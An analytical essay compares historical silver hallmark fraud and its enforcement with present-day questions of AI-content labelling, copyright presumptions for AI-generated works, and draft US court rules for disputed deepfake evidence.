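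A heavy fine had already failed to stop silversmiths from transposing marks. McKinley puts it at £500. If he is right, a silversmith who saved 11s. on a coffee pot was risking about 900 times his gain, so by the usual rule of deterrence the fine should have stopped anyone who thought the chance of being caught was above one in 900. Those who continued either thought detection was almost impossible or didn't expect a court to impose the full sum. A death sentence doesn't help much with either problem, and English juries of the period were known to be reluctant to convict people of capital offences over property.

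The penalties for false marks also went up and down over the centuries without any obvious connection to how much forgery there was.

| Date | Offence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1597 | Forging hallmarks | Pillory, loss of an ear, prison and a fine |
| Before 1757 | Transposing hallmarks | £500 fine |
| 1757–58 | Counterfeiting hallmarks | Death |
| 1783 (Ireland) | Forging or transposing | Seven years' transportation, a fine or prison |
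| 1807 (Ireland) | Forging or transposing | Seven years' transportation |
| 1807 (Ireland) | Cutting out a mark in order to transpose it | £200 |
| 1973 | Forging or transposing | Up to ten years in prison |

Evidence from after 1758 also suggests that the repeal stopped the evasion. People still transposed marks, but to deceive buyers rather than to avoid duty. The Assay Office's guide separates duty dodgers from these other transposed marks, which generally fall outside the years 1720 to 1758. Fraudsters made those pieces, often much more recently, because old silver is worth more than new. Duty dodging ended when it was no longer profitable, and people took up transposition again, despite the law, when they found a new way to profit from it.

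Parliament seems to have reached a similar view of the tax itself. The Assay Office's history says that the duty was difficult to collect and that Parliament abandoned it. Before the repeal, legislators had also tried taxing silver in a way that didn't depend on marks. The 1756 *Act for granting to His Majesty several rates and duties* charged people and institutions for owning more than a certain amount of plate. Such a tax gives people a reason to hide their silver but no reason to fake its hallmark.

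The repeal is therefore enough to explain the end of duty dodging, and the death penalty probably added little. But this is an inference from surviving objects and statutes, and undetected forgeries aren't counted. The repeal also doesn't easily explain why the guide doesn't apply the term "duty dodger" to anything made after the duty returned in 1784.

### The duty mark and the change of 1822

Parliament needed money in 1784, so from 1 December it restored the duty of sixpence an ounce on silver and introduced a duty of 8s. an ounce on gold. The silver rate later tripled to 1s. 6d., according to a schedule of duties on British History Online. If the tax alone had caused the fraud of the 1720s, restoring and tripling it should have caused even more.

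This time the tax had its own mark, the head of the reigning monarch. *The Duty Mark and Stub*, an article from a journal for spoon collectors, quotes an Inland Revenue official who told Parliament in 1856 that the Queen's head "has nothing to do with the quality" of the metal. The Goldsmiths' Company struck the duty mark at the Hall along with the other marks and collected the tax there. ASCAS, an association of silver collectors, reports that the Company received 6d. in the pound for this work. Testing, marking and payment now took place in one building, and nobody had to rely on a maker's own list.

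The monarch's head mark also made old marks less useful for evasion. If a silversmith in 1790 cut the marks out of his grandmother's cup, they would lack the head, which would look odd on a pot in the latest fashion. He could still have paid duty on a small new piece and used its marks, so transposition remained possible, but it cost more and was easier to notice.

The same Act let goldsmiths reclaim the duty on exports, and the Hall struck a figure of Britannia on those pieces to show that it had paid the money back. Exporters complained that striking the mark damaged the finished goods, and the Company withdrew it in July 1785, after less than eight months. Critics of text watermarks similarly worry that marking must spoil the writing.

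The Irish Parliament's *Plate Assay Act, 1783* and the *Plate Assay (Ireland) Act, 1807* punished transposition as severely as forgery. The 1807 Act also fined people who had cut out a mark but not yet used it, so officials could act against someone holding loose hallmarks without having to find the finished piece. The UK Parliament kept this approach in 1973, when it made removing a mark with intent to transpose it a serious offence in its own right.

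In 1822 the leopard's head on London silver lost its crown, and the lion, which had faced the viewer, was redrawn looking left. The Company did not announce the change. Historians think it hoped to catch forgers, who would go on striking the crowned leopard next to the new date letters, but nobody has found a document confirming this. The idea is plausible because an unannounced change would not hurt honest makers, who took their work to the Hall anyway.

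However, changing marks can confuse buyers. From 1867 the assay offices identified imported silver with a letter F, and over the next forty years they changed the marks for foreign plate so often that people found them hard to recognise. Forgery also remained a concern. In 1844 Parliament set new penalties for forging dies, possessing fraudulent articles and altering marked wares. The duty lasted until 1890, when the monarch's head mark was also dropped.

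### Cancelling false marks

The duty dodgers' work is still illegal, 270 years or more after they made it. Under the 1973 Act, a dealer commits an offence by selling a piece with false marks without first submitting it to an assay office, even if the dealer doesn't know the marks are false. A private seller commits the offence only by selling knowingly. An auctioneer breaks the law by offering a fake for sale even if the catalogue calls it a fake, presumably because the marks stay on the object long after the catalogue is gone.

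An assay office may cancel marks if it is satisfied that they are false. If it cancels genuine marks, it owes the owner damages unless it had reasonable cause to think them false. In London, the Antique Plate Committee provides that cause. The committee dates from 1939, meets four times a year, and consists of scholars, dealers, auctioneers and museum curators. Its members check whether the marks are in the expected places. Eighteenth-century coffee pots have marks in a line by the handle or in a cluster under the base, so a neat row in the middle of the base suggests that the marks came from a salver. The members also look for solder lines, marks that are too large for the piece, and lids without marks. Radiography shows patches that the eye misses, and alloy analysis can reveal that one part is newer than the hallmarks on another.

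If the committee finds against a piece, the assay office keeps it until it complies with the law, which usually means cancelling the marks. The guide shows a coffee pot of about 1720 with marks from 1700 let into its base. The pot is now lawful because the office has struck the marks through. The owner still has an old silver pot but has lost whatever the marks added to its price.

Committee members also check saleroom catalogues and dealers' websites, and the assay office asks sellers to withdraw anything suspect. A seller who refuses commits an offence if the piece turns out to be illegal. Auction houses have a financial reason to cooperate, because the buyer of a fake is entitled to a refund and the house may already have paid the person who sold it. Platforms that carry AI content face no comparable financial loss when they miss a mark.

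None of this has stopped skilled forgers. In the second half of the twentieth century, somebody cut steel punches good enough to sell fakes for tens of thousands of pounds. Some of the fake early spoons were so hard to detect that they affected the market for genuine spoons too. Forgers can also cast or electroplate a copy of a real piece, including its hallmarks. A set of forks copied this way can be detected because the marks sit in exactly the same place on each one, whereas an assay office struck every fork by hand, so the positions varied.

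### Enforcement today

Outside the antiques trade, Trading Standards officers in local councils enforce hallmarking law, and they can make test purchases, enter premises and seize goods. The UK government's guidance for them, *Trading Standards* (2019), says that councillors often see the service as a low priority for spending, and that within it hallmarking may rank below product safety and the protection of vulnerable people. Many buyers don't know about hallmarking and don't realise that anyone has cheated them, so few complain, which gives the impression that there isn't a problem. According to the guidance, officers who do investigate will find non-compliance.

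Since 1975, Parliament has required dealers to display a notice in their shops explaining the marks, but the public still mostly relies on a system it doesn't understand. This should worry anyone who plans to measure an AI labelling law by the complaints it produces.

The fines are modest. *Jeweller guilty of hallmarking offences*, in the Journal of Trading Standards, describes a jeweller in Southall, west London, who in 2021 admitted 19 charges under the Hallmarking Act and one under consumer protection rules. He had offered gold for sale without hallmarks, and had to pay just over £7,500 in fines and costs, or about £375 a charge. That is a painful sum for a small shop, but a shopkeeper deciding whether to risk it would also consider the chance of being inspected, which is low because councils send few inspectors.

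Unmarked gold still does not appear to be widespread on Britain's high street, probably because large retailers want the hallmark for its own sake and refuse stock without it. If so, fines matter mainly for sellers whose customers don't check for one.

### Voluntary marks in the United States, numbered marks in India

The United States treats unmarked metal differently and has no assay offices. The National Gold and Silver Stamping Act of 1906 does not require a quality mark on a gold ring, but any mark must be accurate within a small tolerance. An American jeweller can therefore call an unmarked ring gold if it is gold. A missing mark creates no legal presumption about the metal, and the law punishes only false marks. Since 1961, anyone who stamps a quality mark must also add a name or registered trademark. Competitors and customers, who can sue, do much of the enforcement.

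Hallmarking gold jewellery in India was voluntary until June 2021, when the government made it compulsory. The government began with 256 districts that already had a testing centre, which avoided the English mistake of 1697, when silversmiths had to obtain a mark that nobody near them could strike. Jewellers with a small turnover are exempt. Each article now carries its own six-character code, and since April 2023 jewellers haven't been allowed to sell hallmarked gold without this code. A buyer can enter it in a government app to see the purity, the type of article, the jeweller and the testing centre.

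An English hallmark is the same on every spoon that a maker sends in during a given year, so a forger who copies it once can use it on any number of spoons. An Indian code belongs to one particular item, so a copied code fails if the app describes a 22-carat ring and the buyer is holding a bangle. The copy can still pass on another ring of the same sort, at least until two people notice that their rings have the same code. A database of fingerprints can similarly help catch watermarks copied from one picture to another.

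### What doesn't carry over from metal

The English presumption is tolerable because an assay measures the metal as it is now. A cup from 1726 contains the same silver as when its maker finished it, and any assay office can still test it. Owners can therefore replace a genuine hallmark that has been lost, and a forged one on substandard metal can be detected for as long as the object exists.

Whether AI made a picture is a fact about its history, which for most pictures can no longer be determined from the content. An illustrator who loses her provenance record can't have the drawing's origin tested. She can only offer other evidence, such as sketches or witnesses, which weakens with time. A strict default would therefore burden her more than it has ever burdened a silversmith.

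The contrast is less complete than it looks, because a hallmark also shows who tested the piece and when, which an assay can't confirm. Many duty dodgers are good sterling, and their marks are false only about the object's history. To catch them, the Antique Plate Committee relies on solder lines, worn surfaces, old records and experienced people, who sometimes disagree. AI provenance most resembles this part of hallmarking, which is slow and expensive even with a solid object to examine. Image files hold fewer clues of this kind, and saving a file in a new format can remove those it has.

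The problem is worse for digital files because they can be copied without limit. Transposition used up one genuine set of marks for every false pot, and a soft punch wore out. A thousand identical forks would be a sign of fraud, but a thousand identical copies of a photograph are not. Removing false marks also works less well for files. Once the assay office strikes out a false mark, the pot can't deceive anyone again, whereas a platform that removes a false credential from a picture leaves it on every copy people have already downloaded.

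## Whom does copyright law presume to be the author, and does that reward hiding AI use?

Courts can't tell who made a drawing by examining it, so copyright law in almost any country presumes that whoever signed it is the author until somebody shows otherwise. The signer doesn't first have to produce sketches or witnesses. But someone who prompts an AI for images and sells them unedited can sign them just as easily.

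### What a name on a work proves

The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, has contained this rule since 1886, now in Article 15. Under it, a novelist doesn't have to prove to a foreign court that she wrote her own book. The rule also covers a pseudonym that leaves no doubt about who is behind it. If a book appears under an invented name, as *Hypnocracy* did, the publisher can act for the author until the author comes forward.

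EU Directive 2004/48, on enforcing intellectual property rights, repeats the rule almost word for word, and section 104 of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 has its own version. The United States relies on registration instead. An author there owns the copyright from creation, but usually has to register an American work with the U.S. Copyright Office before suing over it.

| Rule | What triggers it | What courts presume | What overturns it |
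|---|---|---|---|
| Berne Convention, Article 15 | The author's name on the work "in the usual manner" | The named person is the author and may sue | Proof to the contrary |
| EU Directive 2004/48, Article 5 | The same | The same, with a matching rule for performers, record producers and other holders of related rights | Proof to the contrary |
| UK 1988 Act, section 104 | A name on published copies, or on the work when it was made | The named person is the author and did not make the work as an employee | Proof to the contrary |
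| United States, 17 U.S.C. 410(c) | A registration made before first publication or within five years of it | The copyright is valid and the facts on the certificate are true | Evidence against the certificate |

An American court decides for itself how much weight to give a registration made after the five years.

The American rule also presumes more than the others. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief in a lawsuit over an AI image, courts presume from a certificate that the work contains copyrightable authorship and that the named author created it. The European rules cover only who the author is. German courts, for example, don't presume from a name that an item is original enough to count as a work. British courts presume originality only if the author is dead or can't be identified by reasonable inquiry.

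In theory, a prompter in Europe must therefore still prove originality, but judges usually find it by looking at the work. In *Painer* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that a portrait photographer can make creative choices about things such as pose, lighting and framing. A judge who sees a carefully lit portrait will infer that somebody made those choices, even if AI generated it, and has no reason to ask unless one of the parties mentions AI.

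*Court Grants Summary Judgment in Aerial Photographer’s Lawsuit Over Manhattan Skyline Image* (PetaPixel, 2026) describes a suit by a photographer named Davidson against a clothing retailer, Blankenship, for using his aerial picture of Manhattan. Blankenship argued fair use but offered no evidence against the copyright registration, so the court relied on it and ruled for Davidson without a trial. Nobody had to establish how he took the picture. That is sensible when the claimant has a genuine photograph, but anyone who registers an AI image as a photograph can use the same shortcut.

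### What honesty costs

The presumption matters for AI images because most countries give copyright only to works with a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tested this rule in the United States by applying to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* with the "Creativity Machine", an AI system he had built, as its author. The Copyright Office refused. Judge Millett (2025), in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, wrote for a federal appeals court in Washington that the Copyright Act requires a human author. For instance, the Act bases the length of copyright on the author's lifetime and passes some rights to the author's widow or widower.

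On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). Thaler had also argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine. The appeals court didn't consider this argument because he had waived it at the Copyright Office. If he had named himself as the author on the original form, nothing in it would have shown that a machine made the picture.

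In *Copyright and Artificial Creation*, an analysis of EU law, Hugenholtz and Quintais (2021) write that the presumption of authorship helps real authors enforce their rights, but that people could abuse it by attributing AI output to a person to hide the lack of a human author. They compare this to copyfraud, in which people claim copyright in things they have no right to, sometimes by threatening YouTube creators with the platform's automatic takedowns. The United States punishes fraudulent copyright notices, but most EU countries have no similar offence, and the 2004 directive doesn't address false claims of authorship.

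In 2021, Hugenholtz and Quintais thought it unclear whether this fraud would become a serious problem in practice. That was a fair view when few people could get a saleable picture out of a prompt. It is harder to hold now, although the evidence is limited because successful cases go undetected.

One possible reply is that honest AI users lose less than Thaler did. Hugenholtz and Quintais divide creative work into conception, execution and "redaction" (selecting, editing and finishing). AI mostly takes over execution, so a person who plans a picture and then reworks the output may have made enough free choices to be its author. They don't think it matters that the user couldn't predict the output, as long as it stays within what the user broadly intended. Under this test, the retoucher, who paints over AI images, risks little by disclosing AI use. The prompter might still get nothing, because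 they doubt that a user who only enters a prompt has made enough creative choices. *Copyright and the Expression Engine*, which they wrote after generative AI had spread, restates these criteria but leaves aside what copyright is for when machines can supply substitutes for most creative works.

Lawmakers could also remove the motive for hiding AI use by explicitly protecting AI output. The UK Act gives copyright in a "computer-generated" work, one with no human author, to whoever made the arrangements necessary for its creation. This copyright lasts 50 years from the year of creation, while ordinary copyright lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. A prompter who makes a picture at 30 and dies at 80 would get 50 years by being honest and about 120 by claiming to have painted it. The difference hardly matters for most pictures, since nobody will pay for them after 50 years, so the British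 rule reduces the temptation to lie, at least in principle. But it is doubtful whether the rule fits the European standard of originality, and in the three decades after 1988 it produced only one court decision, which didn't settle the point. The government has since consulted on abolishing the rule.

### The American duty to disclose

The United States has gone furthest in countering the incentive to hide AI use. In March 2023, the U.S. Copyright Office published guidance on registering works that contain AI-generated material, which it later expanded into a full report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). If a work contains more than a trivial amount of AI-generated content, applicants must disclose that content and exclude it from their claim. This duty resembles the older one to exclude material by other people or in the public domain, for which a phrase such as "some preexisting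 material" is enough.

An applicant who discloses AI use gets a narrower registration. In 2022 the artist Kris Kashtanova registered a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, without mentioning that Midjourney had made its images. The Copyright Office found out from social media posts. In February 2023 it replaced the registration with one that covered the text and the arrangement of words and pictures but not the individual images. Anyone can now read in the public record what Kashtanova doesn't own, which helps both people who want to reuse the images lawfully and people who just want to copy them.

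An applicant who conceals AI use risks two penalties. Under 17 U.S.C. 411(b), a registration with wrong information cannot support a lawsuit if the applicant knew it was wrong and the Copyright Office would have refused registration had it known the truth. The Office's brief cites *Oliver v. Meow Wolf* (2023), in which a court invalidated the registration of someone who had knowingly failed to exclude another person's material. Anyone who knowingly misstates a material fact in an application can also be fined up to $2,500.

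The "knowingly" condition is hard to meet. In *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022), a fabric designer had registered 31 patterns in a single application, which the rules didn't allow because it had not published them all together. H&M, which had lost a jury verdict over one of the patterns, argued that the registration was invalid. The Supreme Court held that an applicant who gives wrong information because of a mistake about the law doesn't do so knowingly, and that the same is true of a mistake about the facts. Courts don't have to believe every claim of a mistake, and they can treat wilful blindness as knowledge.

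This gives some protection to people who sincerely believe that writing prompts made them the author of an AI-generated work. That belief isn't absurd, since the courts haven't finished deciding when prompting counts as authorship. But the protection covers only the registration. If the defendant proves that AI made the picture, the claimant still has no copyright in the AI-made part.

### Is the penalty large enough?

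Suppose someone copies a registered picture, and the owner can expect to collect $5,000. This is well within what American courts can award for a work registered in time, which runs from $750 to $30,000, or up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. Let *F* be what the owner collects by claiming to have made everything, *N* what an honest, narrower claim would bring, and *β* the chance that the other side exposes the AI use. If exposure always leads to losing the claim and paying the maximum fine, hiding AI use pays when

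(1 − *β*)*F* − 2,500*β* > *N*

If the prompter is honest, he has no valid claim, so *N* is 0 and hiding AI use pays as long as the chance of exposure is below 67%. The retoucher could honestly collect, say, $3,000 for the parts she painted, so hiding pays for her only if that chance is below 27%.

The difference arises because losing a registration takes away only what the holder would otherwise have had. The prompter wasn't entitled to anything, so his only real penalty is the fine. The retoucher loses a claim she could have kept by filling in one more box on the form. If she registers again correctly, she usually can't get the fixed statutory awards for copying that began before the new registration. The American sanction therefore works better on people who contributed a good deal themselves than on those with the least right to copyright.

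Legal costs may deter more than the fine does. An American court can order the losing side in a copyright case to pay the winner's legal fees. If exposure also cost the owner $20,000 in legal fees, the prompter would gain financially from hiding AI use only if the chance of exposure were below 18%, and the retoucher only if it were below 7%. But these costs arise only if a dispute gets far enough, and a prompter who sends demand letters can drop the matter when someone objects. The calculation also overstates the risk of a fine, because imposing one requires a criminal prosecution.

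An applicant who tells nobody about using AI is unlikely to be found out until an opponent in court demands the working files. The Office examines about half a million applications a year and, according to its brief, relies on the information in the application and any correspondence with the applicant. It discovered Kashtanova's use of Midjourney through her own posts, and Jason Allen's, described below, through national press coverage.

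### How many applicants disclose

The number of registrations that disclose AI material is growing quickly from a low base. The Copyright Office had issued hundreds by January 2025. By that May it had issued more than a thousand, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *How to navigate the distinction between AI-generated material and AI-assistive use*. Schliep (2026), in *Copyright Head Touts 6,000 Registrations Of Human-AI Works*, put the total above 6,000 on April 21, 2026. Three weeks later Shira Perlmutter, who heads the Office as Register of Copyrights, told a Senate subcommittee that it was above 7,000, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

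Roughly 6,000 registrations disclosed AI material in the year to May 2026. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Facts at a Glance* lists 415,780 registrations of all kinds in the 2025 fiscal year, so the share disclosing AI material was about 1.4%. The compliance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many of the works contained enough AI material to need a disclaimer. If one in ten did, about one in seven of those applicants disclosed it, and if one in fifty did, most of them disclosed it. One in ten seems closer to the truth, given how widely people now use AI to write and illustrate, but that is a guess.

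The total does show that thousands of people preferred a narrow registration to a false broad one. They may be honest, or they may have decided that they own enough of the work that lying isn't worth the risk. Either way, the disclosure rule gets information from people who stand to gain from registering, as a penalty default should.

### How much human work is enough

The incentive to hide AI use also depends on how much credit an honest user gets. Perlmutter told the Senate that selecting, coordinating and arranging material can count as human authorship. But Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Review in AI Authorship Case* (2026) notes that there is no clear threshold for how much human contribution is enough. *Allen v. Perlmutter* is the case most likely to clarify this.

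In 2022 Jason Allen's picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won a prize for digital art at the Colorado State Fair. He had entered it as made "via Midjourney". That September he applied to register the copyright, naming himself as the only author and not mentioning AI. When the Copyright Office asked for his prompts, he declined to provide them but described them in general terms. He said he had entered prompts at least 624 times, chosen one of the resulting images, touched it up in Photoshop and enlarged it.

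The U.S. Copyright Office agreed that Allen's edits were creative and offered to register them. Allen refused to exclude the Midjourney image, so the Office refused to register the whole picture, and he sued in September 2024. The Office argues that he caused the refusal himself, since he could probably have had a certificate by adding a short disclaimer.

The legal question is whether a prompt is more like an order to a printer or a request to an artist. American courts have held that someone who tells a printer exactly how to put together a set of maps can be the author of the result, because the printer only carries out instructions. Someone who describes to a programmer what software should do isn't its author, because the programmer decides how to express it. The Copyright Office puts Midjourney users in the second group, because the software doesn't treat prompts as direct instructions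 and starts each image from random noise, so users don't control much of what appears. On this view, the 624 attempts weaken Allen's claim, since a user in control wouldn't need so many.

Allen's strongest answer is probably that choosing one picture out of hundreds is a creative act. European scholars have argued over a similar idea since 1968, when the Swiss lawyer Max Kummer proposed that an artist turns a found object into a protected work by presenting it as art. Hugenholtz and Quintais call that theory controversial, but accept that personal selection contributes to originality. *Artificial intelligence and copyright*, an encyclopaedia article, records another objection, that the Office has reversed its usual test by asking whether an AI-assisted work contains more than a little AI, when for a photograph or a song it asks whether there is at least a little human creativity. The Office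 replies that it applies the same threshold to any material the applicant didn't create. That seems to describe the disclaimer rule accurately, although a photographer never has to disclaim what the camera did.

Both sides had finished their written arguments by spring 2026, and the law firm McBrayer expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of the year. The case was still pending on May 28, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). If Allen wins, many prompt writers would get copyright and lose most of their reason to hide AI use. If he loses, later applicants may conclude that he should not have disclosed his use of Midjourney.

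Brumfiel (2026), in *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art*, reports on a second legal dispute, over Tung Tung Sahur, a stick-like cartoon figure that became one of the best-known characters in a wave of AI-made internet memes. Its maker used only seven prompts. Under the Office's reasoning, the outcome would be the same for seven prompts as for 624, because neither number gives the user control over what the software draws.

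### Courts that ask for proof of the creative work

Some courts outside the United States have put the burden of proof on the person who claims copyright in an AI image. In 2023 the Municipal Court in Prague heard a claim against a law firm that had copied an illustration from the claimant's website. The claimant said openly that DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, had made it from his prompt, which asked for two parties signing a contract with only their hands showing. The court ruled that the image was not a work, because no person had created it, and that the prompt was at most an idea, which copyright doesn't protect. It also found that he hadn't proved the image came from his prompt, because his only evidence was his own statement.

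A month later, the Beijing Internet Court reached the opposite result in *Li v. Liu*. Li had made a picture of a young woman with the image generator Stable Diffusion and posted it with a tag saying that it was an AI illustration. Liu used it to illustrate a poem online. Li showed the court his prompts and settings and how changing them altered the picture. The court held that these choices reflected his own aesthetic judgement and made him the author. It ordered Liu to apologise and pay him 500 yuan, about $70.

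Later Chinese rulings depended on the quality of the claimants' records. A court in Changshu sided with a designer who could log in to Midjourney and show the successive versions of a picture. In Zhangjiagang, a court rejected a claim over pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs after the claimant couldn't reproduce them. In 2025 the Beijing Internet Court turned down a claimant who hadn't kept the original records of how an image was made and offered a later reconstruction. The court expected claimants to show their creative input with records from the time, such as prompts, revisions and selections.

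These rulings treat disclosed AI use more generously than the Copyright Office does, but only for people who keep good records. They also leave some of the incentive to hide AI use. Article 12 of China's Copyright Law contains the same presumption as the Berne Convention, so someone who signs an AI image and never mentions AI is presumed to be its author when a case begins. Li had to demonstrate his process because everyone knew he had used AI, and the claimant in Prague lost because he admitted it. Requiring records only from people who disclose AI use further discourages disclosure.

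Courts could remove that disadvantage by asking every claimant for records, even when nobody has mentioned AI. Painters, photographers and novelists would then have to prove their authorship, which the law has presumed since 1886. The Leiden Law Blog warns of "a creative process audit" and points out that copyright rules concern finished works rather than how they were made.

### What creators can keep, and what they can fake

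A painter can keep sketches, photographs of the work in progress and a layered digital file. A writer can keep drafts and a document's version history. Someone who works with AI can keep prompts, settings and rejected images. Programs such as Stable Diffusion also let users record the seed, the number that determines the random starting noise. With the same model, settings and seed, the software will normally produce the same or an almost identical picture. Reproducing the image this way is good evidence of how it was made, though it doesn't show how many others the user considered.

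Much of this evidence is easy to fake. A person can trace a sketch from a finished picture, and a language model can write three clumsy drafts of a finished story. In July 2024 developers released Paints-Undo, a model that generates the stages by which someone might have drawn a finished picture, from line sketch to colouring. Users can turn its output into a video that looks like a recording of an artist at work. The ordinary dates on a computer file prove little, because the owner can change them.

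A record is harder to fake if somebody else holds it. Users can't control an AI company's log of their prompts and images, so a live login is more convincing than screenshots. A creator can also have an independent service date the hash of a draft, which proves that the draft existed by then without revealing it. This guards against records invented after a dispute began, the weakness that the Beijing court identified in 2025, but not against someone who planned the deception and had false sketches dated before publishing the picture.

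No such log can prove that someone didn't use AI. Midjourney can confirm that Allen entered 624 prompts, but it can't rule out that a painter used another account or another company's software. Third-party records are therefore most useful to people who admit to using AI and want credit for their part, while people who paint by hand have to rely on evidence that an AI user can imitate.

Lying about the process in court carries more risk than lying on a registration form. Federal perjury carries up to five years in prison, while the maximum fine for a false application is $2,500. A prompter who would readily sign a picture may hesitate to swear that he drew the sketches, especially if a lawyer will ask him how.

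Judges could also wait to ask for records until the other side has produced some evidence of AI use, such as a watermark in the earliest copy of the file. This would protect a painter who had thrown away her sketches until someone had a concrete reason to doubt her, but it would also protect a prompter who had stripped the watermark before signing the picture.

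## What do courts infer when the origin of evidence is disputed?

Rule-makers for the U.S. federal courts have drafted a rule, not in force, under which judges would look into a suspected AI fake only after the party challenging it had produced some evidence of fakery. Copyright law presumes that whoever signed a work is its author, whereas evidence law generally requires a small amount of proof that a picture is genuine before a jury sees it.

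### How a recording reaches the jury

Under Rule 901(a), the judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find that a photograph of a flooded station is genuine. One witness who says "I was on that platform, and this is what it looked like" is usually enough, even if the judge has doubts.

When nobody saw what a camera recorded, many courts admit the recording under the "silent witness" theory, which relies on evidence that the equipment worked properly and that nobody altered the result. According to Delfino's *Litigation Strategies for Deepfake Evidence*, an opponent can challenge such a recording by calling an expert who has found a problem in its metadata.

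A written certificate can also replace a technical witness. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, such as server logs. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a phone or disk, which a technician typically verifies by comparing hashes. Neither certificate does much to rule out a deepfake, because a technician can truthfully certify an exact copy of one.

Once the judge admits the photograph, the opponent can still cross-examine the photographer, call experts and argue that the picture is fake. The jury decides whom to believe. Capra (2024), a law professor who drafts rules for the federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, warned that a judge may admit a deepfake under Rule 901's mild standard, and that jurors may then believe it because deepfakes are so hard to spot.

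### The two steps of draft Rule 901(c)

*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) includes a working draft of a new Rule 901(c). Under the draft, a party who says that generative AI fabricated an item must first present evidence from which a reasonable person could find fabrication. Only then must the party offering the item persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

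Suppose the station's owner sues an insurer over flood damage and offers the photograph as evidence. The photographer testifies that she took it at six that morning. The insurer's lawyer replies that anyone can make such a picture with AI in seconds. That objection applies to every picture, so it isn't evidence that this one is fake, and the judge admits the photograph, as judges do today.

Now suppose the insurer has more evidence. The owner can supply only a compressed copy without camera data, the photographer subscribes to an image generator, and a driver whose train stopped there at ten past six says the platform was dry. The judge doesn't have to believe the driver. If a reasonable person could conclude from this evidence that AI made the picture, the owner has to prove to the judge that it is authentic.

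The photographer's word will ordinarily no longer be enough to authenticate the picture. The committee reasons that a witness may sincerely mistake a deepfake for the real thing, though this fits a man identifying his brother's voice better than a photographer describing her own picture. Because her word isn't enough, the owner looks for the original file in the phone's backup and for a passenger's video of the same water. If the judge is 60% sure that the picture is authentic, the jury sees it, and the insurer can repeat all its arguments to them. If the judge is only 45% sure, the jury never sees it, although it probably would under the present rule.

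This goes further than an ordinary rebuttable presumption, because the challenger's evidence also raises the standard that the other side has to meet.

How often that happens would depend on what counts as evidence of fabrication. In a memo of September 15, 2026, Capra suggested that the committee's note list eight possible signs, including missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps, gaps in the chain of custody and the lack of an original file (Brinsa, 2026, *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*). Brinsa points out that at most two of the eight concern anything a person could see or hear in the item. The rest concern its records and circumstances, so whoever holds a file's history has an advantage.

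Missing metadata is a poor sign on its own, since most social media platforms discard it. If judges accepted it alone, a challenger could force an inquiry into almost any picture downloaded from social media, and the first step would screen out very little. The list makes more sense if judges look for several signs together.

### Genuine evidence called fake

Courts already reject unsupported claims that evidence is fake, without needing a special rule. In *State v. Amyda*, decided on October 9, 2026, the Iowa Supreme Court upheld a conviction for sexual abuse that rested partly on a video. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) reports that the victim had been asleep but recognised her bedroom, her clothing and a tattoo on the defendant's hand. The defence cited well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video,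 and the court called its argument speculation.

The police in that case never recovered the device that made the video and couldn't establish its digital history. Both gaps resemble signs on Capra's list, so under the draft rule a defendant in federal court might have had a better argument for an inquiry. The victim's detailed identification would still have been strong evidence at the second step.

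In *Huang v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs asked Tesla to admit that a video of Elon Musk discussing the safety of its Autopilot system was authentic. Tesla refused, arguing that Musk's fame could make him a target for deepfakes. According to Mitchell in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, the court rebuked the company because it worried that every famous person could use this excuse to disown recorded statements. But Mitchell finds the few rulings so far badly inconsistent.

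The liar's dividend is the benefit people get from dismissing real recordings as fakes. Furman's committee thinks existing rules can deal with it in court, and cites two cases that didn't involve AI. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court approved a judge's refusal to let a defendant show jurors how easily text messages can be faked, because nothing tied the demonstration to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a defence lawyer told the jury without any basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The defence won, but the court then threw out the judgment. That is a serious penalty for a false accusation of forgery, though it depends on the judge noticing.

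Canadian judges have taken a similar approach. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, describes *R. v. Medow*, in which an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. Under the Council's non-binding guidance, judges should neither accept such a claim merely because the technology exists nor dismiss it without considering it.

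### Fabrications that came to light

In September 2025, Judge Victoria Kolakowski in Alameda County, California, dismissed *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake video of a witness. The video was crude enough to make her suspicious, but she might not have questioned a more convincing one.

In Texas, a confidential informant gave the federal government fabricated audiovisual material convincing enough to produce an indictment. Prosecutors later dropped the case, and the informant was sentenced for obstruction of justice. Brinsa, who describes the case, stresses that nobody has established that AI made the material, and that the docket contains no ruling on its authenticity. Draft Rule 901(c) would not have prevented the indictment, because the Federal Rules of Evidence, apart from those on privilege, don't apply to grand juries.

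The committee learned of the Texas case from a judge's answer to a survey. In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research body, surveyed federal judges, and 931 (45%) responded. Fifteen of them (1.6%) said that a party had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake, and most of the fifteen had seen this only once. This suggests that such challenges are rare in federal courts. The survey did not measure how many fakes went unchallenged, and it did not cover state courts, which hear most family disputes.

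The state faces a different problem when it has to prove that something is AI-made. In September 2026 a jury acquitted the influencer Jaxen Cole in New Hampshire's first deepfake prosecution. Sandle (2026), in *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap*, treats the case as a sign of how hard this is to prove. But jurors don't have to give reasons, so the verdict alone doesn't show that they doubted the material's origin.

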